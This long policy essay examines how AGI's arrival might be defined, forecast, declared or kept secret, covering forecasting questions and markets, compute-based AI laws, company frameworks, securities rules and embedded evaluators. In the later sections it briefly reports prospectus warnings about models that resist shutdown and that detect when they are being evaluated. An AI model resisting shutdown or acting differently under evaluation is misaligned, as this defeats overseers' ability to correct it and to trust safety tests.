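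Many mathematicians and computer scientists were astonished. In thezvi's summary, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson responded with the same two-word expletive four times. But people who agreed about the proof still disagreed about AGI, as Musk and LeCun's exchange showed two days later. Shane Legg, by then Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, moved forward a forecast he had held for nearly two decades. VentureBeat judged that a threshold had been crossed but stressed that people still chose the problems and supplied the initial strategies.

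The proof settled so little partly because of how AGI is defined. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in the scheme that Hendrycks and colleagues devised, so a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would add nothing to its score. Under the Charter's definition, theorem-proving counts for little because very few people earn a living by it. Both definitions were written to measure breadth, so a machine could settle the most famous problem in mathematics without coming much closer to meeting either, though a mathematician might find that absurd.

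New abilities are also unusually easy to notice in mathematics. The problem was famous, people had agreed on its exact wording, and anyone with enough computing power could check the answer within a day. There would be no equivalent of Lean for checking whether a model had become better than any human at managing a factory or diagnosing rare diseases. Its users might argue for years over whether it was better or had just been lucky with its customers.

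### How long could a secret last?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI companies can't keep secrets for long because hundreds of thousands of people work in the field. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most six to twelve months behind the American leaders. This is a good argument about methods, which employees take with them when they change jobs, but a weaker one about a single model on a company's own servers, because far fewer people know what that model can do.

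Even so, employees often want to talk about their results. Alpöge found his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis late on 15 November. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he then messaged Amodei to ask whether he could announce it so close to Anthropic's stock market debut. He published five days later. Anthropic had a plausible reason for delay, and few people knew of the result, but the company would have had trouble asking a mathematician to withhold such a proof for a year.

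Other employees speak out because they are worried. thezvi mentions an open letter from a former Anthropic employee in early December, and the news about GPT-6.1 Astra reached the press before OpenAI had a replacement ready. Letters and leaks are better for revealing that something is wrong than for establishing what a model can do, because outsiders can't test a former employee's claim that a system is frighteningly capable without access to the system.

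Outside evaluators can test an unreleased model if the company gives them access. OpenAI has agreed to have some evaluators work inside the company, and METR has examined Anthropic's models. But the public version of METR's report on Anthropic has redactions, so evaluators may know how capable a model is and not be free to publish it. One commentator suspects that the redacted parts include Anthropic's perplexity scores, though he says he has no inside information.

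Anthropic may also be silent about those scores because of American securities rules, which make a company's lawyers very cautious about new statements after its shares begin trading. Anthropic's quiet period lasts until 14 December. If it published a new figure, investors could ask why that figure was not in the documents for the share sale. The rules apply whether or not Anthropic has something to hide, so its silence alone does not show that it does.

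Competition probably limits secrecy more than conscience does. OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs about VP and VNP on the same day, and their best public models were two points apart on Epoch's index in September. If Halden built AGI with a two-month lead and said nothing, a rival could announce its own by the end of the quarter. Halden would then have given up two months of sales and the credit for being first. A developer with a lead of several years could wait much longer, but no public evidence suggests that anyone has one.

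Several developers could still stay silent together if they all had the same reason. The closest example is the encryption discoveries, where rival companies withheld the details while supporting the government's advice. Those companies had a specific danger to avoid, and the government was involved. Developers would find it much harder to agree to hide AGI in general, because each would be tempted to sell it and they would first have to agree on what they were hiding.

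Leaks and competition can expose a secret only if someone inside the company knows it. Pachocki expects important new abilities at the next levels of perplexity, but says he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. Its researchers noticed the leap in mathematics because they had been giving their models open problems for more than a year. If they hadn't, people might have used the same model to write software all autumn without knowing how good it was at mathematics.

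## Surveys and forecasting questions that have to define arrival

Anyone who forecasts AGI has to say in advance what would count as AGI and who would decide that it had arrived. Forecasters have to resolve each question, meaning settle it with a yes, a no or a date, even if people argue for years over whether Astra qualifies. Resolution rules differ so much that the same machine could settle some questions immediately and leave others open indefinitely.

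The simplest way to decide whether AGI has arrived is to appoint a judge. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on catastrophic risks for 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasting. According to Hadshar, one question was how likely the philosopher Nick Bostrom was to affirm that AGI existed. Question writers then don't need a detailed definition of AGI, but forecasters have to predict Bostrom's standards as well as the progress of AI.

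### A majority of a panel

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey that instead used a vote to define AGI's arrival. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, members of the institute's standing panel gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of them would vote that AGI exists.

The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

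- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

This standard is demanding, but it settles several questions that OpenAI's Charter leaves open. It specifies which humans the system must beat and fixes their performance at the 2025 level, so the standard doesn't get harder to meet as professionals improve with AI tools. If an hour of an actuary's work costs $80, the system may cost up to $400 for the same work. The word "every" probably delays arrival the most, because a system that beats nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants still fails if it is a mediocre actuary. A footnote in the same report summarises the standard differently, as beating "the top human performance" on most non-physical work,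 which would be harder still.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. If it did, the median expert expected agreement by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 figure is easy to misread because it assumes that the panel agrees at some point before 2100. Multiplying by the 80% chance of agreement puts the experts' overall forecast at roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so it passes 50% only in the late 2050s. These numbers are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

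Predicting a vote also differs from predicting the event. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects to how the institute reported an earlier survey of the same panel. Panelists had estimated what share of the panel would describe AI progress as "rapid" in 2030, but the institute's report presented the answer as the probability of rapid progress. Someone who answers 25% may be certain that a quarter of the panel will say "rapid", which rules out a majority, or may see a one-in-four chance that everybody will. The AGI question avoids this confusion by asking for the probability of a majority, but a panelist who expects AGI in 2040 and thinks colleagues will take five years to admit it should still answer 2045.

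The panel's recent forecasts have been too cautious. In the same survey, experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a model that managed 3.1 hours. The institute had already acknowledged in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that test results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most and experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

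That is a good reason to expect AGI earlier than the panel's median, but it doesn't tell us how many years earlier, because the errors concern test scores, while the panel's definition also depends on price, a company's willingness to sell, and the last few occupations.

### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from its users. One of its most popular questions comes from Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, and the last words of its title are "and publicly announced". To count as "weakly general", a single system has to do four things:

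- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award for chatbots;
- resolve ambiguous pronouns in Winograd schemas, short sentences that require some common sense;
- beat three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages;
- learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play.

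The second question drops "weakly" and sets harder tests. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has a copy with the same conditions, titled *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*. The system must hold a two-hour conversation using text, images and audio with judges who are trying to expose it. It must also assemble a complicated model car, answer exam questions in many subjects and solve job-interview programming problems.

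The second question can resolve through a public demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. In each case the official date is the day someone first publicly described the system and its abilities. A model that its developer keeps secret therefore has no date, and if the developer reveals it later, the date will be the day of the disclosure.

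The table shows the median forecasts on several dates. The figure for March 2026 comes from a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, and the others come from Metaculus.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | – |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |

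Metaculus users expect the first general AI almost two decades before the experts expect their panel to agree on AGI, even though the panel doesn't require any physical skill. The two groups may disagree about AI, but much of the gap probably comes from their different criteria. Passing four tests, including one that involves a model car, is a lot easier than outperforming good professionals in every office occupation.

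### Why the easier milestone moved later

The median forecast date for weakly general AI moved almost 16 months later over about a year, while AI models were improving quickly. This is surprising because *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of five kinds of expert forecast, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years.

Much of the shift in the median may be arithmetic. In July 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI would arrive by 28 December 2025. That date passed and the question stayed open. Removing that 25% and changing nothing else would put the new median at the old 62.5% mark, halfway between the old median, in May 2027, and the old upper quartile, in May 2030. If the probability was spread evenly between those dates, the new median would be November 2028, slightly later than the actual one. Forecasters could therefore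 have moved the date without becoming more pessimistic about AI. The harder question had much less probability to lose, since its lower quartile in October 2025 was still three years away.

The question stayed open partly because its conditions date from 2020 and developers have little reason to test their models on them now. One condition is based on the Loebner Silver Prize, a Turing test, and the Loebner Prize is defunct. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) called that condition the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which judges try to defeat the system. A trader quoted in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement that one system meet every condition.

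A current model might meet all four conditions if someone tested it, in which case the median partly reflects how long forecasters expect it to take before anyone does. The best models might instead fail one of the tests. The obsolete conditions are a plausible reason for the delay, but the forecasts alone can't confirm it.

### Betting on the announcement

Other questions depend on what someone says about a system rather than what it can do. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a listing on a cryptocurrency wallet's website, gives the rule for one such market. The market pays out "if OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI" by the end of 2029, and OpenAI verifies the outcome. In April 2026 the price implied a 44% chance. Despite the market's title, people who bet on "yes" would lose if OpenAI built AGI but didn't announce it by then.

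Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* is worded more strictly. A company must "officially" announce that it has achieved AGI, and phrases such as "AGI-like" and "near-AGI" don't count. On a strict reading, Brockman's "I do think we're there" in September 2026 is not an official announcement, because he offered it as a personal view.

In June 2026, traders put the chance that a company would announce AGI before 2030 at 71%. The experts' forecasts imply about a 20% chance that the panel will agree on AGI by 2039. If both figures are right, there is at least a 51% chance that a company will announce AGI before 2030 and the panel will still not have agreed by 2039, which would make the announcement premature by the panel's definition. But the figures come from different groups, and the traders may be more optimistic about AI than the experts.

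Such rules at least make some questions easy to settle. Metaculus asked *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* In October 2025 its users gave this a 1% chance, and the question resolved to "No".

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will any national government publicly declare that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has been achieved* counted statements by governments but excluded those by companies and researchers. An American official saying "OpenAI has achieved AGI" would have resolved it, but OpenAI's president saying the same thing would not.

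### Shane Legg's forecast

Shane Legg forecasts a capability, which could arrive without anybody announcing or selling it. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI would also be capable of exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expected it three to six years after minimal AGI.

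He also proposed a test in which the system would first have to pass all the typical human tasks. Teams of people with access to every detail of the system would then spend months searching for a weakness, and it would qualify if they found none. Only the developer's own staff could run this test on a secret model.

In September 2026 Legg was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and said it was premature to declare that AGI had been achieved, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. By the end of November he had raised the figure to 65%, as the business magazine Inc. Russia reported alongside the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and other recent results. That increase implies he considered the new evidence almost twice as likely if AGI arrives by 2028 as if it doesn't. The change is substantial but not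 dramatic, which makes sense if mathematics was already one of AI's strengths. Inc. Russia writes only "AGI", but the new figure is presumably also for minimal AGI.

Some forecasters avoid the term AGI. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also notes that people who discuss "timelines" often have different milestones in mind. A company could reach his milestone without releasing anything, but outsiders may still hear about it, since he describes several forecasters shortening their timelines after METR reported from inside Anthropic.

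### One system, kept private for a year

On 1 March 2028, the hypothetical company Halden finishes a system that would pass all of Metaculus's tests, meet the panel's standards for performance and cost, and fit Legg's definition of minimal AGI. Halden uses the system privately until 1 March 2029, when it publishes a full description and starts selling access, but it never calls the system AGI. In September 2029, most of the panel agrees that AGI exists. No other company builds or announces anything similar.

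| Rule | During the private year | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Legg: minimal AGI by the end of 2028 | Already true, but outsiders can't tell | Correct, though it looks wrong on 31 December 2028 |
| Metaculus: both questions | Open | 1 March 2029, once someone confirms that the system meets the conditions |
| Forecasting Research Institute: panel majority | Not AGI, because nobody can buy it | September 2029 |
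| Market: OpenAI announces AGI by the end of 2029 | Open | No |
| Market: any company announces AGI before 2031 | Open | No |
| Government declaration, with a later deadline than RAND's | Open | Yes only if an official declares it |

The first three rules give dates up to 18 months apart for the same system. If Halden had kept the system secret permanently, it would never have caused the Metaculus questions or the panel's to resolve. If Halden had charged eight times the cost of human labour and the price had then halved every year, the system would have taken about eight months to meet the panel's cost condition.

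If the system had leaked and a newspaper had described it accurately in September 2028, Metaculus might have had to use that date, because its rule accepts any public report. But the words "publicly announced" in the question's title suggest that Halden itself would have to make the announcement. The question's alternative title, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, ends with "publicly known of", which fits a leak much better. The panel's answer would not have changed, because the system would still not have been for sale.

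Halden could also have announced AGI in September 2028 but refused to sell it. The market on whether any company would announce AGI would have paid out immediately, while the panel would still have had no AGI to vote for. The expert panel in OpenAI's October 2025 agreement also depends on a company announcing AGI first, but it then has to check the claim. The market requires no check, so Halden could have triggered the same payout without having AGI.

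## Laws, company rules and plans that depend on a definition

Forecasters can leave a question about AGI open for years with little harm, but legislators have to decide sooner which companies a law covers. Those who wrote the main AI laws avoided having to define AGI by leaving it out and relying on quantities a developer can look up, such as computing power and revenue. The terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" still appear mainly in promises and official documents that nobody can enforce.

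### What the laws measure

The European Union's AI Act applies to "general-purpose" models. The term sounds like AGI but sets a much lower standard, which ordinary chatbots meet because they can do many different tasks competently. Stricter duties, such as testing for serious risks and reporting serious incidents, apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can also apply the stricter duties to a model below that threshold if it considers the model equally capable.

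California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and applies its heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, whose final text closely follows California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Threshold | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations for presumed systemic risk | Mostly outside the Act until the model reaches the market |
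| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Large developers must assess the risks of internal use and send summaries to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same two thresholds | Probably much as in California |

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token of training text. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would therefore need about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold for the EU's presumption but slightly below California's threshold of 10²⁶. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, they would pass 10²⁶ in about 12 days.

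None of these laws depends on anyone declaring AGI, so Brockman's claim in September 2026 did not change OpenAI's duties under them. He also told reporters that the US government had reviewed Astra and asked for no changes. Constantin points out that this review is voluntary and that the government expressly does not treat it as approval to release a model. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself, but only once the model is on the market.

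Compute is easy to measure, but a fixed threshold goes out of date. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 could be matched in 2029 with only 1.25 × 10²⁵. The newer model would be far below California's threshold and barely above the EU's. Legislators could lower the number, but the law would then also cover many older, weaker models.

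### Superintelligence in official documents

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to AP, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it creates no legal duty that depends on whether a system is superintelligent.

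Four days earlier, the US government had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The Chinese government's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both names could describe the same meetings, but the American one suggests talks about a future technology, while the Chinese one could also cover chatbots or factory robots. If the two governments ever agreed to restrict "superintelligence", they would first need to establish whether they meant the same systems.

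In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) distinguishes "low" AGI, a commercial product under ordinary regulation, from "high" AGI, which a state treats as a matter of survival and develops in secret. According to the international relations research he draws on, officials partly create this distinction by how they talk. Calling commercial AI a threat to the nation can justify emergency measures, but only if firms and the public accept the description. A model could therefore move from one category to the other without any change in what it can do.

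His distinction is useful, but "high" and "low" describe who controls a system and how, not how capable it is. A government that calls a model superintelligent may be trying to justify controls on it, and the label is weak evidence that anyone has tested the model.

### What the companies have promised

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a rival that is close to building AGI and to help it instead, but only if the rival is safety-conscious and "value-aligned". OpenAI planned to settle the details case by case but gave an example of a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

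That condition no longer seems remote. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes "powerful AI" as, among other things, smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. In a June 2026 essay, he wrote that such AI was likely if the trend linking computing power to ability held for another year or two. If OpenAI accepted that forecast and considered Anthropic safety-conscious, it would have to ask whether it was time to help its main competitor.

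OpenAI could answer no in many ways. It could say that Amodei was describing his own company's prospects, that powerful AI is not the Charter's AGI, or that OpenAI would get there first. The Charter names nobody else to decide. A premature declaration could also make the promise meaningless, because if OpenAI already has AGI, as Brockman believes, no other project can come close to building it first.

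Both companies also have rules based on specific abilities. OpenAI used its Preparedness Framework to rate Astra "critical" for cybersecurity. Under the framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, executives decide, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI makes the decision itself, as it would under the Charter, but the question is narrower, and outsiders can partly check the answer by testing the model.

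Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for regular risk reports, which outside reviewers examine and the company may redact before publication. One of Anthropic's thresholds is "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress", meaning that AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the company told investors that it might soon cross this threshold but had not identified any current model that had done so. Anthropic also admitted that it had sometimes been slow to notice its development accelerating, and might fail to notice in time in the future.

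This is an unusually direct admission that a developer could miss an important change in its own laboratory. The threshold concerns the pace of research, which depends on staff, chips and luck as well as the models. If Anthropic doubled its researchers' computing budget and their output then doubled, the researchers would struggle to tell how much of the gain came from Claude.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the development its threshold is supposed to flag. After reading the company's share prospectus closely, thezvi concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to competitors if that plan fails. Such a company might set its threshold late or interpret borderline evidence in its own favor. It could also take the threshold more seriously than anyone else, because its staff see the effects first.

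In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing unilaterally if a suitable competitor came close to AGI. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic would let in outside evaluators unilaterally, but would slow its development only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. Anthropic's position is less generous but perhaps more believable, since a company that stops alone gives up its business and may not slow anyone else down.

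### What a company can tell its investors

People who buy shares in a US public offering can sue over a material falsehood in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In March 2024 two investment firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused them of claiming to use AI in ways they did not.

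A company gets some legal protection by stating a claim as an opinion. In its 2015 *Omnicare* decision, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a prospectus isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about the basis for it that investors would expect to know. For example, the statement "We believe we have built AGI" in an OpenAI prospectus might mislead investors if the company had tested the model on paid work in 44 occupations, found that it usually did worse than professionals, and left that out.

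Vague wording also helps a company in court, because American judges often dismiss lawsuits over statements too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. A judge might put "We have achieved AGI" in that category, but a specific claim such as "our model does the work of a median accountant" could lead to an expensive trial.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed publicly on 26 October, gives the company's public purpose as responsibly developing and maintaining "advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. The company also warns of incidents involving "frontier AI", in passages AP quotes in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A confidential draft that Reuters saw in September also used the term "Powerful AI". According to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, this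 meant AI that can outperform top human experts in nearly all cognitive domains, run for weeks with little human help and control laboratory equipment and robots.

None of the quoted passages mentions AGI. The draft's definition of Powerful AI also sets a much higher standard than most definitions of AGI. A system could do most office work as well as an ordinary professional and still fall far short of the best experts in nearly every field. Anthropic could therefore have a system that many people would call AGI and truthfully tell investors that Powerful AI had not yet been developed.

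Risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's public filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. They include models that resist shutdown, and progress that outruns the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard new models. Reporters treated these warnings as extraordinary, but thezvi thought the company was playing down the danger to look like a normal business. Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings at the University of Florida, noted that long lists of risks are common. Warnings help protect a company from later lawsuits, so the length of the list is a poor measure of candour or danger.

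The details of a warning can be more informative. American courts have held that describing an event as a mere possibility can mislead investors if it has already happened. Anthropic writes that it may soon cross its threshold for AI-driven progress and that no current model has done so. Investors could sue if the company already knew otherwise.

Anthropic has to state on the cover of its S-1 prospectus that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document, and that telling anyone otherwise is a crime. The SEC's staff can still privately press a company to substantiate its claims. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) describes how to look for signs of this pressure by comparing successive drafts, though a change may also reflect new events or management's own choice. If a company's description of its best models became more modest between the first and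 final drafts, outsiders would have reason to ask why.

Securities law does much less to prevent silence. In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that investors cannot sue for a pure omission under the main federal anti-fraud rule. They can sue over half-truths, which are statements that mislead because of what they leave out. If Halden, the hypothetical company from earlier examples, had listed shares and a secret AGI, it would have no general duty to announce the system, but it would have to avoid misleading investors in anything else it said about its research.

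A company and its executives have a stronger duty to disclose when they trade its shares. Suppose Halden is worth $500 billion and its executives see a 20% chance that the new model will double that value. That chance adds $100 billion to the company's expected value, which investors would want to know. Executives who bought shares without disclosing it would risk an insider trading charge, and Halden could face a similar claim if it bought back its own shares. A developer could keep AGI secret from investors for a while, but could not lawfully profit from the secret in the stock market.

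### Inheriting someone else's definition

A government or business that doesn't want to define AGI can adopt a developer's definition, but Aguilera Briones argues that it then adopts the developer's interests too. He calls the ability to resist this "definitional sovereignty" and divides it into three powers: writing or contesting a definition, certifying whether a system meets it, and revising it with accountability to the public.

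Suppose a country lets public agencies make decisions without human review if they use a system that "its developer recognises as AGI". The developer gains customers each time it recognises a system as AGI. If it later adopts a looser definition, the law will cover more systems without a vote by legislators. A stricter definition could be equally harmful if a law imposed taxes or safety duties on AGI, because fewer systems would be subject to them.

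Aguilera Briones uses OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft to show how unequal the parties can be. The two companies redesigned the AGI terms twice within seven years. A country that had copied OpenAI's definition into its laws would have had no part in those negotiations.

He is especially concerned about Latin America. In a regional index he cites, 19 countries receive about 1.12% of the world's investment in AI while producing about 6.6% of its economic output. Their governments seldom lead the laboratories or standards bodies that set the thresholds. He doesn't expect each country to write its own tests. A country could instead become what he calls a "contesting taker", which costs much less than building a competitive AI industry. A contesting taker uses a foreign definition but has enough experts to document the definition's faults and refuse later changes.

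Aguilera Briones discloses that wider adoption of his ideas would benefit him professionally. His argument is also limited, because states depend on others for more than definitions. A state could write its own excellent test for AGI and still be unable to apply it because the model is on a foreign company's servers. Definitional sovereignty is of little use unless the state has access to the systems or can turn to someone trustworthy who does.

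### One public definition, or none

The strongest reason for one public definition is that it would make results comparable across countries. If every country used the same test, a developer could test its system once, and a small country could rely on the results without employing its own examiners. Companies would also find it harder to announce AGI under whichever definition suited them. Aguilera Briones accepts these benefits and objects only to adopting a shared standard without the power to contest it.

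But people define AGI differently depending on their purpose, and a public definition would have to choose between them. A labour ministry may care whether AI can do most jobs, while a defence ministry needs to know whether it can plan a cyberattack, and no single threshold serves both. Suppose an international body defined AGI as matching the median professional in 90% of occupations. A model that had mastered cyberattacks and little else would not qualify, and the body's announcement that it wasn't AGI could reassure people who ought to be worried.

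If rules leave out the term "AGI", people can still argue about AGI without anyone's rights depending on the outcome. The main AI laws show that this can be done. A law about biological weapons can instead refer to help with making them, and a contract for accounting software can specify an error rate.

Some agreements, however, need a concept of general ability to serve their purpose. OpenAI's promise to assist a competing project is meant to prevent a race to build a system that can do nearly everything, and a list of particular dangers would not fully replace the idea of such a system. The parties to such an agreement should write their own test, name the judge and say how either can be changed. They could call the condition "AGI" or anything else without changing their obligations. There is a good case for dropping the term "AGI" from most rules and a weaker one for adopting a single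 official definition.

### Three triggers in three situations

A rule can take effect when a developer declares AGI, when a model's training passes a compute threshold, or when tests show that a model has a specified ability. The table compares these triggers in cases where a developer declares AGI accurately, declares it prematurely, or has it but withholds the declaration.

| Trigger | Accurate declaration | Premature declaration | Withheld declaration |
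|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Works, but only when the developer chooses to speak | Misfires: duties or rights begin without AGI | Misfires: nothing happens |
| Compute | Works if the model is large enough, often before anyone declares AGI | Ignores the claim, but may cover a large, weak model | Works only if the law covers internal models and this one is large enough |
| Tested capability | Works if the tests cover the relevant ability | Works: a model that fails the tests triggers nothing | Works only if someone tests the unreleased model and reports the result |

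A declaration of AGI is a bad trigger for safety duties because the developer decides whether to make one. The duties give it a reason to stay silent, and if it does, the duties may never take effect.

A compute threshold is harder to get around by rewording a definition, but current laws leave a gap. Suppose Halden trains an AGI with 4 × 10²⁵ operations and uses it only inside the company. The model is large enough for the EU's presumption, but the EU law doesn't apply because the model is not on the market. California's law covers internal use, but only for models above 10²⁶ operations. Halden could therefore run its AGI for a year without either law applying.

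Tests come closest to measuring what regulators care about, but they depend on the model behaving the same way under evaluation as it does in normal use. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic wrote in its draft prospectus that models may detect that they are being evaluated, which significantly limits what it can learn about their safety. It added that a model may develop unexpected abilities that go unnoticed until after release. A law based on tests for specific abilities would miss any ability that nobody had thought to test.

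### What a regulator could do

A regulator can combine the triggers, using compute to decide which models to examine and tests to decide which duties apply. The rule can require a model to meet both conditions or only one. Suppose the compute threshold catches 90% of the models that should worry a regulator, the tests catch 80%, and their errors are unrelated. Requiring both would catch 72% of these models, while acting on either would catch 98%. Acting on either would also burden more harmless models, so it suits light duties such as filing a report better than heavy ones such as delaying a release.

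A declaration of AGI could still be a useful reason to ask questions. For example, a regulator could require any developer that publicly claims AGI to publish its definition and evidence within 30 days. This would add little work for a company that had already done the tests, and would make an empty claim more embarrassing. Some developers would respond by saying "the AGI era" or "sort of AGI", so the rule would need to cover similar phrases, and lawyers would dispute which ones count.

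The regulator can't rely on public announcements to learn about systems that a developer keeps to itself. It might ask each large developer every three months for the compute and main test results of its most capable internal model. It would need only to notice when the best internal model had moved far ahead of the best public one, and could do that without deciding whether the internal model was AGI.

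### What an employer could do

Suppose a company employs 200 people to process invoices, and a supplier announces that its new model is AGI. Replacing 100 of them would save $6 million a year if the model can do their work. If it can't, rehiring and correcting mistakes would cost $9 million. The company should replace them immediately only if it thinks the chance that the model can do the work is above 60%.

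At a 50% chance, replacing the staff immediately would lose $1.5 million on average. A three-month trial costing $500,000 would be better. If the trial reliably showed whether the model worked, the company would have a 50% chance of saving $4.5 million over the remaining nine months and would otherwise save nothing. After paying for the trial, it would gain $1.75 million on average in the first year.

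The trial is equally useful if nobody declares AGI. An employer that waits for an official declaration could lose $6 million a year while a model already on sale could do the work. It would find such a model if it kept testing models on its own invoices, whatever their developers called them. The employer can't test a model that its developer refuses to sell, but it couldn't buy that model anyway.

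Figures on how other businesses use AI may suggest where to start. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) mentions an index in which Anthropic publishes aggregated information about how people use Claude across the economy. The index is useful for seeing what people try to do with one company's product, but frequent use doesn't prove that the product does the job well.

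Decisions that are hard to reverse deserve more caution. If 20 of the 200 employees leave each year anyway, the company could leave those jobs empty while it learns what the model can do. It should be slower to cancel a four-year apprenticeship scheme because AGI has been announced, or to sign a ten-year lease on a larger office because it hasn't.

### Checking from outside and from within

Most of these rules depend on what developers choose to test and report. Outside verifiers can help if they examine the model as well as the company's paperwork. The external auditor in the White House accord could confirm that a company followed its own procedures and still learn little about what its best model can do.

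Insurers often act as outside examiners in other industries because they lose money if they underestimate a danger. CBS News reports that Anthropic warned investors that insurers, perhaps even the whole industry together, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. AI may therefore lack a large group of people who are paid to be sceptical of developers' claims.

Embedded evaluators are employed by an outside organisation but work inside an AI developer, with access to models that the public can't use. They are the most direct response to a developer withholding a declaration of AGI, since they could notice a large gap between its internal and public models. Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to the idea in September 2026. In December, thezvi cautiously described OpenAI's arrangement as "at least some form of embedded evaluators".

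Much would depend on the terms, including which models evaluators may see and what they may publish. A good arrangement would let them send a short warning to a regulator without the company's approval. They could report that an internal model was far ahead of the public ones without giving technical details, which would protect most trade secrets. Evaluators who work beside the same people for years may come to share their outlook, so the outside organisation would do well to rotate them.

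The reports California requires on internal use of models cover catastrophic risk, so a developer that considered its very capable model safe might have little to report. The reports also depend on the developer assessing that risk honestly and competently, although a false report would expose it to penalties.

Federal legislation could strengthen these duties or remove them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that progress is now too fast for transparency laws to be enough. It opposes federal legislation that would override state laws unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the company's own proposal. A weaker federal law that displaced California's could leave regulators with no regular reports on internal models. Anthropic is also asking Congress to judge other proposals against its own, a small example of the influence that worries Aguilera Briones.

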